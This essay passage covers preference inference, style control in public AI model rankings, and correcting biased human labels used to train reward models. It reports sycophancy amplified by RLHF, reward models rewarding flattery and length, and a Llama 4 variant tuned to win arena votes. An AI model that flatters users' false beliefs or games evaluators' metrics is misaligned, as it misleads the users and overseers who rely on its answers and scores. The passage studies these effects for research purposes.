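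Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Each of the three tests relies on one. Invariance assumes that a certain feature is irrelevant, reflection assumes that a considered judgement has more authority than a first reaction, and an external standard assumes that the measured outcome is what people want. The theorem also applies to randomized experiments. An experiment can show that order changes 14 votes in 100, but people have to supply the premise that order shouldn't matter.

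Researchers in this field commonly assume that people choose better options more often and err only at random. Reward models usually rely on this assumption too. It singles out one explanation of a person's choices, but only by treating every systematic bias as something the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that even under a standard model of this kind, choices reveal only differences between the values of actions, not the values themselves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that when people weigh the future inconsistently, their behaviour generally contains too little information to identify which course of action would be best for them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that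 a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

People often agree when they judge one another's biases, so they must share some assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also collect evidence of disagreement. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagreed about which answers to puzzles like Savage's were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The theorem shows that an aggregator can't discover biases from data alone, without any judgement about what matters. It doesn't rule out correcting a bias when nearly everyone shares the judgement, for example that the order of two answers shouldn't matter.

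### Can anyone purify a preference?

Economists have argued about a similar problem since experiments showed that people's choices depend on apparently irrelevant circumstances. Welfare economists traditionally judge policies by whether people get what they prefer, and they infer those preferences from people's choices. If the choices conflict, economists must either decide which ones to count or find another measure.

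Bernheim and Rangel leave some conflicts unresolved. They count $x$ as better for someone than $y$ if that person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is worded, values it at between $3 and $5. A review site could similarly report the invented hotel as "between 4.0 and 4.3", but it would still have to choose a position for the hotel in its search results.

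Bernheim and Rangel narrow such ranges by setting aside choices in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit. Evidence from outside the choice, such as a test of what the person knew, can identify these cases. Asking people which of their own choices should count is less useful, because their answer is another choice that also depends on the circumstances in which they make it.

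Infante and colleagues object to a wider programme, which includes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges". Its supporters want to "purify" preferences by working out what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues say this assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology offers no mechanism that would produce such preferences. The popular division between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking doesn't supply one, because reflective thinking evolved later and may not work without the automatic kind. Even SuperReasoner, who has none of Joe's failings, may have no fixed ranking of cake and fruit.

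The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. For example, a woman who cares about her health sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it every time. She would presumably choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by distinguishing procedural rationality (how a mind forms its attitudes) from structural rationality (whether those attitudes fit together). On the structural view, her purified preference is the one she would have if her attitudes were consistent, and no hidden mechanism has to produce it.

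That answers the psychological objection, but people can usually become consistent in more than one way. The woman could give up cake or stop worrying about her health, and a mug seller could settle on $3 or $7. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticized, but maintained that his reply still implies an inner rational agent. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden later defended applying this charge to most work in the field.

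Bernheim's answer seems stronger because it gives up the idea of "true preferences". On this view, people weigh the many aspects of an experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights can depend on the circumstances. A choice is mistaken only if the person misunderstood the facts and would choose differently after understanding them. Calling a choice mistaken is therefore a claim about the person's beliefs, which researchers can test. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism.

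This answer carries a heavy burden of proof. In a well-known study, shoppers bought less when shelf prices included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers treated the purchases made without tax on the label as the mistaken ones. Bernheim objects that the researchers' own survey found shoppers knew about the tax, so the labels might have changed what people cared about rather than what they believed. By the same standard, an operator can't call the restaurant's extra 0.4 an error just because it disappears when guests use the other door.

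*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two principles. One is that what is good for a person should not depend on context, and the other is that the person should decide what is good for them. It is hard to keep both when someone's choices vary with context.

Most corrections to reviews don't need purified preferences. An operator can run an experiment to learn what actual guests would have entered if they hadn't seen the average, and can check dates to learn how promptly an assistant returned students' work. The critique applies when an operator claims to know what a guest "really" thinks of the food, apart from everything that influenced the guest. Infante and colleagues suggest describing such cases more modestly, as regularisation. Someone modelling unemployment may give everybody one home address, though some people have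 two and others none, without claiming to have found their true home. An operator could likewise say that it has put scores on a common basis.

### Preferences as a target for AI

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes a "preferentist" approach, on which an AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and an AI that serves many should do the same for their combined preferences. The paper argues against treating preferences as basic, either in explaining what people do or in deciding what an AI ought to do. The electric heater shows why this matters for summaries. Adding up the buyers' preferences gives 80 in favour and 20 against, while examining the reasons behind them draws attention to the plug.

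*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality itself as a norm that people learn from their society. If that is right, a reflection test partly measures how well people have learned their society's norms. For example, a drinker may withdraw the high rating for the $90 wine because they have learned that knowledgeable people aren't supposed to care about the price. The paper's appeal to Occam's razor is less convincing. Its theory is meant to explain the same behaviour as preference-based theories with fewer assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations also fit all the behaviour and are shorter than the realistic ones.

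A system that measures preferences may also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so high satisfaction doesn't show whether a system has respected its users or changed what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a simple version, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. Similarly, a summary that praises a hotel's quiet rooms could lead guests to notice quiet and rate the hotel by it, and next year's reviews would seem to confirm that guests had always wanted quiet. To find out what guests cared about without that influence, the aggregator's operator would need reviews from people who hadn't seen the summary.

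## Adjusting public rankings of AI models for style

A model arena is a website where people compare unnamed AI models. A user enters a prompt, reads replies from two models and picks the one they prefer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Voters see no running average that could influence them, and if the site places the answers at random, neither model gains from its position. But voters still see how the answers look, and long answers with headings, lists and bold text tend to win. The arena has to decide whether its ranking should give models credit for that.

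Three public arenas adjust their rankings for style. The best-known is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. The French government runs another, Compar:IA. The company Scale AI runs the third, Showdown, which interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask for a comparison.

### How style control works

Arenas turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers to the same regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it with four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths and $z_f$ is the difference between the answers in feature $f$, then

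$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f)}}.$$

The regression estimates the model strengths $s$ and the style coefficients $\gamma_f$ together from the same votes. The arena then ranks models by $s$ alone, so the ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, giving $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, and then standardizes the result to get $z_f$. Before standardization, a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

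Arenas usually report model strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A coefficient $\gamma$ therefore equals $400\,\gamma/\ln 10$ points, or about $174\,\gamma$. On Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 percent higher odds of winning. That is a coefficient of $\ln 1.19$, or 0.174, which equals about 30 points. Between two otherwise equal models, the one with the extra bold text would get 54 votes in 100 instead of 50.

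A ranking adjusted for style can differ from what people actually choose. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model, and people compared the results blind. In the second of two rounds, the best agent-trained model had an adjusted rating of 1,061 and a reference model trained by the chipmaker NVIDIA had 1,054, which is practically a tie. But when the arena paired the two, NVIDIA's model won 39 of 65 battles and lost 18. Some of these battles used web search, and the ratings exclude those that did. Voters preferred NVIDIA's answers as written, while the adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers didn't differ in length and formatting.

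### What counts as style

In 2024, LMSYS found that length mattered far more than the other features. Its coefficient was 0.249, worth about 43 points, while lists, headers and bold text were each worth 3 to 5 points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the estimated effect of each depends on which other features LMSYS includes in the regression.

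Adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS had opened its post by asking why Claude ranked so low when anecdotal experience suggested it should rank higher, so the new ranking was closer to what people in the field expected. That is mildly reassuring, but if an arena keeps adjustments because they confirm its expectations, its rankings will end up reflecting those expectations. LMSYS acknowledged a more basic weakness, which is that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and an analysis of past votes can't separate the two effects. It said it looked forward to running randomized trials.

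Other arenas count different features as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also adjusts for loading time, because users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from 2nd to 7th. But if the reasoning improved the answers, the adjustment also removed some of the credit the model deserved for them. Scale AI's adjustment for formatting looks easier to defend. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through its software interface, and it rose from 9th to 5th when the ranking stopped penalizing it for that.

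In 2025, Arena extended style control to emoji and tone, using a language model to label each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time. Arena attributes the wins for very negative answers to requests such as "Roast me". When someone asks for an insult, tone is part of the request, so voting for the better insult isn't a mistake.

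Arena hasn't applied the same correction everywhere. Huang and colleagues report that the style-controlled ranking has been the default view of its text leaderboard since May 2025. But in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched its web search leaderboard back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default. It had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently and wanted to study this first. Waiting was sensible because a coefficient learned from chat could easily be wrong for answers full of citations.

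Coefficients can also differ between arenas that both rank ordinary chat. Huang and colleagues applied Arena's method to 795 votes from the first round of their own arena and got a coefficient of 0.29 for lists, compared with Arena's 0.03 in 2024. Their coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second. These estimates are rough because there were so few votes, but the interval for lists (0.12 to 0.49) excludes Arena's figure. An arena should estimate these coefficients from its own votes and keep re-estimating them.

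In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from one-to-one chats, a tenth of which it had been turning into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. The correction for position is uncontroversial, but the one for organization is more debatable, since people who chose to chat with one company's model may simply like how that company's models write. It still seems right, because a general ranking shouldn't give a company extra points for having its existing customers cast the votes.

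### Llama 4 and tuning for votes

When a ranking rewards style, developers have a reason to train for it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second-place ranking on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", not the one Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the ranked model's head-to-head comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

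Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta had not tuned the released version for the arena, "so it's further down". Yann LeCun, who was then leaving as the company's chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

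Style control offered only limited protection. It moved the experimental version from second to fifth, while the standard version ranked 32nd. Scores in that part of the ranking were close together, so the gap in rank exaggerates the gap in score. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from features that the adjustment didn't measure, such as emoji and tone, and some from more helpful answers. But a developer who knows which features an arena adjusts for can tune a model for the others.

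Huang and colleagues saw this process on a small scale. After the first round, in which the longer answer won 72 percent of decisive votes, they gave each AI agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training, without mentioning length. Five of the ten agents produced models that wrote longer answers. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens to 508, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below. Some of the added length was probably useful, since a fifth of the model's earlier answers had been shorter than 150 characters, and many of those must have left out something the user wanted. Across all ten models, though, changes in human ratings had no clear relation to changes in benchmark scores.

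Arenas can also limit tuning through their rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to data let some companies overfit to the arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of its facts. For example, LMArena says open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard, not 8.8 percent. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, and Arena shares conversation data with them. But Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes since the model's public release. If a company previews a model publicly on Arena and then releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. Such rules would have caught the Llama 4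 substitution more reliably than any regression.

### The Compar:IA votes

The best evidence on how style control changes a ranking comes from Compar:IA, which the French Ministry of Culture runs with the state's digital directorate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, who works for Compar:IA, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models. They reconstructed what each voter had on screen when voting, because 11 percent of the conversations continued afterwards and text added later could not have influenced the vote.

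They found no position bias. Model A won 49.94 percent of the votes, and with this many votes, chance alone would often produce a difference that small from 50 percent. But they also describe the even split as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published data. The split is evidence about voters only if A and B are the positions voters saw.

Bold text had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature, at the 19 percent higher odds discussed above. Headers were associated with 9 percent higher odds, lists with 7 percent and emoji with 4 percent, while code blocks made no detectable difference. Adjusting for formatting alone hardly changed the ratings overall, and the old and new ratings correlated at 0.985. But Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th. When many models have similar ratings, a change of a few dozen points can move a model twenty places.

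Zilinskas and colleagues then added length and several measures of language to the regression. The most important was variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 17 percent higher odds of winning. The additions reduced the figure for bold text to 11 percent, because longer answers also use more bold. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. However, the added features improved predictions of individual votes only slightly. The regression with formatting alone predicted the winner correctly 63.5 percent of the time and the full one 64.2 percent, on the same votes used to fit them.

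Visitors to Compar:IA see a style-controlled ranking by default and can switch the control off. On 27 July 2026, switching it off greatly changed some prominent positions.

| Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Someone who expected GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium will find the adjusted ranking more believable. But for two Gemini models, the adjustment moved the ranking further from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. The index gives Gemini 3.1 Pro about 155 points and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash about 140, but Compar:IA ranked the newer model ten places below the older one before the adjustment and fifteen places below after it.

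### Agreement with capability tests

If the goal is to measure capability, an index that doesn't use arena votes can serve as an external standard. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared each version of the ranking with the Epoch index, using the 38 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.635 for the fully adjusted ranking.

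These figures favor the raw ranking, but 38 models are too few to settle the matter. To see how much the result depended on the choice of models, Zilinskas and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from the 38, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlations for each. For the formatting adjustment, the 95 percent interval for the change ran from −0.079 to +0.054, so the adjustment could have made agreement noticeably worse or somewhat better. For the full adjustment, the interval ran from −0.199 to +0.005, which barely includes zero and gives operators a reason to be wary of subtracting everything measurable.

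Adjusting for formatting also lowered agreement with the six other capability benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, though each of the seven intervals includes zero. The benchmarks cover many of the same models, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on others, so the chance of seven drops by luck alone is higher than the 1 in 128 it would be for independent coin tosses. When the researchers compared Compar:IA with four versions of LMArena's ranking, adjusting for formatting raised agreement slightly every time. But LMArena's voters may like bold text for the same reasons as Compar:IA's French voters, so agreement between the two arenas doesn't show that either is accurate.

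The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest among the live examples, because neither has a matching score in the index. It therefore can't show whether those two moves were improvements.

Even a clear drop in agreement wouldn't prove that voters had judged well. The companies with the best models might also take the most trouble over formatting, and voters might reward the formatting itself. In that case, the voters' error would push the better models up, and removing it would make the ranking a worse guide to capability. An operator who cares only about capability might reasonably leave the error in, but one who wants to know how people judge content would still have to remove it.

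### Bias or quality

Suppose two models, A and B, differ only in that A's answers contain one standard deviation more bold text, and A wins 54 votes in 100. The bold might make A's answers look better organized than they are, in which case the models are equally good and style control is right to take 30 points from A. But A might use bold because it has organized its answers well, which helps readers find what they need sooner. Then A deserves its lead, and style control removes it by mistake. Both explanations predict the same 54 votes, so more votes of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

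The regression accounts for differences in quality between models by estimating a separate strength for each one. In effect, it tests whether a model wins more often than usual when it uses more bold than usual. But a model may use more bold when it has more useful points to arrange, and the association would then reflect the points as much as the bold.

Zilinskas and colleagues found a pattern that seems to favour the first explanation. In a regression that included only formatting, bold text was associated with 30 percent higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 7 percent higher odds when they had asked at least one follow-up. Perhaps voters rely on appearance until they have better evidence. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have harder questions or read more carefully from the start.

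An arena could separate the explanations by showing the same answer with bold text to some randomly chosen voters and without it to others, paired with the same rival answer each time. If the bold version won more often, the formatting itself was changing votes. If both versions won equally often, it wasn't, and subtracting the coefficient for bold text would remove the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if formatting acts as a cue for voters who know little else about the models, it should matter more after one question than after several.

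This is an invariance test, so someone would still have to judge whether bold text ought to matter. Some evidence suggests that it should. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they were learning. An arena could check for the same benefit by asking voters a factual question about the answer they had just read. If those who saw the bold version did better, it would be hard to call a preference for bold text a bias.

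Length is harder to test this way, because making an answer longer usually adds content. An experimenter could pad the answer with empty sentences, but voters' reaction to padding wouldn't show whether they were right to prefer a long answer that covered more of the question.

### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and state what each adjustment removes. This fits the evidence and serves readers with different needs. Someone who will read answers in a chat window may benefit from good formatting and can reasonably start from the raw ranking. A ranking adjusted for formatting is more useful to a programmer who feeds answers into other software, which may discard the bold text.

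They also say that arenas should specify the adjustments in advance, so that an operator can't try several and publish the one whose winner it prefers. The choice makes a large difference. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when they adjusted for formatting alone and 43 when they adjusted for everything. Publishing both rankings won't stop companies from advertising whichever ranks them higher, and most visitors will probably look only at the first one. Compar:IA describes its default as removing the influence of length and formatting. That is accurate, but a visitor could easily think the adjusted ranking measures only quality.

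## Correcting the human preference labels that train AI

An arena can publish a raw ranking beside an adjusted one and let visitors choose between them. A developer doesn't have this option with a reward model, because its scores go to a training algorithm, which can't discount them for raters' preference for long answers as a reader could. If some answers score well only because of a bias in the labels, the chatbot will learn to write more answers like them.

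### How a small bias grows

Suppose raters compare two equally good replies to a grieving user, one of them slightly warmer. They should split evenly, but 53 percent choose the warmer reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace what a shift of this size does. A reward model that fits the labels exactly will score the warmer reply higher by $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximize its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$ and the lead is $\Delta r$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by

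$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is a factor of 3.3, so a chatbot that used to give both replies equally often would give the warmer one 77 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it would do so 92 percent of the time. (These values of $\lambda$ are only illustrative, and real training stops short of the ideal.)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the same effect for sycophancy, which in their paper means agreeing with a user who is wrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot on people's preferences. If a share $p$ of the chatbot's answers agree with the user's mistake before training, ideal training changes that share by

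$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. A chatbot that almost never accepts a false claim has a $p$ near 0, so training hardly changes it. The exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards, so a few agreeing answers with such rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

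Light training may not increase sycophancy even when most of the labels favour agreement, because the effect depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine pairs, but only 10 percent of the time in the tenth pair, where the mistake is dangerous. The log-odds average −0.04, so the reward model will slightly favour correction.

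Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour sycophancy by adding a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X", to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers got a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the rest.

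### Length and agreement

Reward models can add errors that the labels don't contain. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as preference labels. Early in training, a model predicted the winner 82 percent of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. It had learned that longer answers usually win before it learned much about why they win. Longer answers won more often in the votes too, but the models' predictions depended on length more than the votes did. This dependence weakened with more data and larger models.

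Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the gap more directly. They used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, which had a correlation of −0.12 with their choices. For a strong reward model, the correlation was +0.36. The models they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs of answers. Reward models agreed with people most on lists, which people also liked, and least on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

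A developer can measure this kind of error by comparing the output with the original judgements, as with a summarizer that changes the tone of its reviews. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and its performance on a general test of reward models held steady. This repairs the reward model but leaves open whether the people were right.

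Correcting for length can also discourage good answers. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two chatbots on open-ended tasks. For each prompt, the algorithm compares 16 answers, reinforces those with above-average scores and discourages the rest. If the developer builds a preference for short answers into the score, a good long answer can drop below the average, so the algorithm discourages it. In one analysis, a length adjustment switched about 12 percent of answers from reinforced to discouraged or the reverse.

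Weng and colleagues instead chose which answers to reinforce by quality alone, then reinforced the shorter ones among them more strongly. When each method cut length by about 30 percent, theirs kept 98 to 102 percent of the improvement from training, while two existing methods kept 68 to 76 percent. These percentages depend on how improvement is measured. They come from an average over three benchmarks scored by an AI judge. For one of the chatbots, training without any length control raised the AI-judged creative-writing score from 47.5 to 80.6 but lowered the instruction-following score from 53.0 to 40.1.

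Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on raters who like being told they are right. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Newer evidence suggests the bias is smaller and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much the answers in three sets of human preference labels agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

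| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| True factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. In HH-RLHF, collected by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture different values. Much of the preference for agreement concerns true claims, where agreeing is correct. A developer who subtracted the same amount from every agreeable answer would penalize the chatbot for confirming that Paris is in France.

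Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that avoids this by subtracting a penalty only when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy at its original level also changes the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. But someone must first determine that the belief is false and that the answer endorses it, which is hard when the answer only hints at agreement. The researchers haven't tested this minimal penalty in training.

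### Giving suspect labels less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) correct labels one at a time. They illustrate why this is needed with a famous puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If raters prefer chatbot answers that contain the same mistake, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher.

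The Bradley-Terry model can include a number $\beta$ for how reliably people choose the better answer:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

If $\beta$ is 0, people choose at random, and as it grows they choose the higher-scoring answer more consistently. Developers usually give every label the same $\beta$. Horter and colleagues ask an LLM judge for the chance $D$ that a particular label reflects a cognitive bias, and set

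$$\beta = \text{logistic}\big(k(\theta - D)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}.$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which the weight is one half, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls around it. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a label with $D = 0.2$ gets a weight of logistic(3), or about 0.95, and one with $D = 0.8$ gets logistic(−3), or about 0.05.

Suppose four people compare the two answers about Linda and three choose the wrong one. If every label has a weight of 1, the reward model scores the right answer $\ln 3$, or 1.1 points, below the wrong one. Now suppose the judge rates the three mistaken labels as more suspect, assigning 0.8 to each of them and 0.2 to the correct one. The best fit then scores the right answer about 2.6 points above the wrong one.

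The judge assesses both the question and the answer the person chose, so if the person avoids the bias, their label keeps almost full weight. When the weight depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, the trained model did no better than with no correction.

### What the experiments found

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number seen), the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Only 21 of these were in the test. CogBias has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, and the team used every bias except social stereotyping. They reduced every question to two options, the right answer and the one a bias would suggest.

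The team simulated biased raters instead of having people label these pairs. For each question, they created three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the right answer. They trained a reward model on the labels and then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4 percent of the CogBias test questions correctly. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly afterwards, for different mixtures of labels.

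| Right labels : biased labels | Every label weighted 1 | Weights set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The 1.8 percent figure shows how strongly training can amplify errors in the labels. A quarter of the labels were right, but the trained model almost never was, because training pushed it toward whichever answer scored higher. Other fixed weights, such as 0.5, inevitably did equally badly, because multiplying every $\beta$ by the same number rescales the scores without changing which answer scores higher.

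On BRU, the corrected model was right 49.2 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 10 percent for the uncorrected models. With two options per question, that is no better than chance. It is still a large improvement over a model that reliably picks the biased answer, but it doesn't show that the corrected model learned to reason about sample sizes or sunk costs.

The judge probably influenced the results more than the formula suggests. For CogBias the team used $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.40$, which gives a label with $D = 0.2$ a weight of 0.998 and one with $D = 0.8$ a weight of about six millionths. With these settings, the method does little more than keep the labels the judge agrees with and discard the rest. The team compared its method only with fixed and random weights. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would have been a useful comparison, because if it did equally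 well, the simulated people's labels would have contributed nothing.

The correction also worked better when the judge was more accurate. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer in 98 percent of pairs. On CogBias, it was a small Mistral model that sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards. Horter and colleagues therefore checked it on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores where necessary, after which it was right in 82.2 percent of pairs. The correction raised the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, but made almost no difference for the four on which the judge was close to guessing.

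Twenty examples are enough to identify a judge that is nearly always wrong, but not to tell reliably whether a judge that is only slightly better than chance is right more often than wrong. If a developer reverses the scores of any judge that gets fewer than 10 of 20 right, a judge that is right 60 percent of the time would be wrongly reversed about one time in eight.

Because all of these questions had known right answers, the team could simulate the errors, choose $k$ and $\theta$, check the judge and measure the result. When raters choose between two condolence letters or two jokes, there is no answer key to check the judge against, so success on Linda doesn't show that the method works on matters of taste. A judge could confidently call a fondness for sentimental letters a bias, and the reward model would learn to score plainer ones higher.

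### The assumption of true preferences

Horter and colleagues assume that people hold "true preferences", which cognitive bias can hide, and that the reward model should recover what people would say without the bias. They hardly need this assumption for the Linda problem, because the laws of probability determine the right answer whatever the person prefers. Someone who picks the wrong answer has misjudged a probability, and many would presumably change their answer once they saw the mistake.

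The assumption matters more for other tendencies the paper lists, such as feeling losses more keenly than equal gains or wanting rewards soon. A retired teacher might prefer a chatbot's cautious investment advice because a loss would upset her more than an equal gain would please her. A judge could call that loss aversion and give her label less weight. But if the distress is real, it is a good reason for her to avoid the risk. No one can work out what she truly prefers from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so the judge has to supply its own view of which feelings ought to count.

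The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism. Its defence is that it reinterprets labels only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for errors of logic. For attitudes to risk or time, the experiments show that people's choices depart from a particular standard of rationality, which doesn't prove that people are mistaken about what they want.

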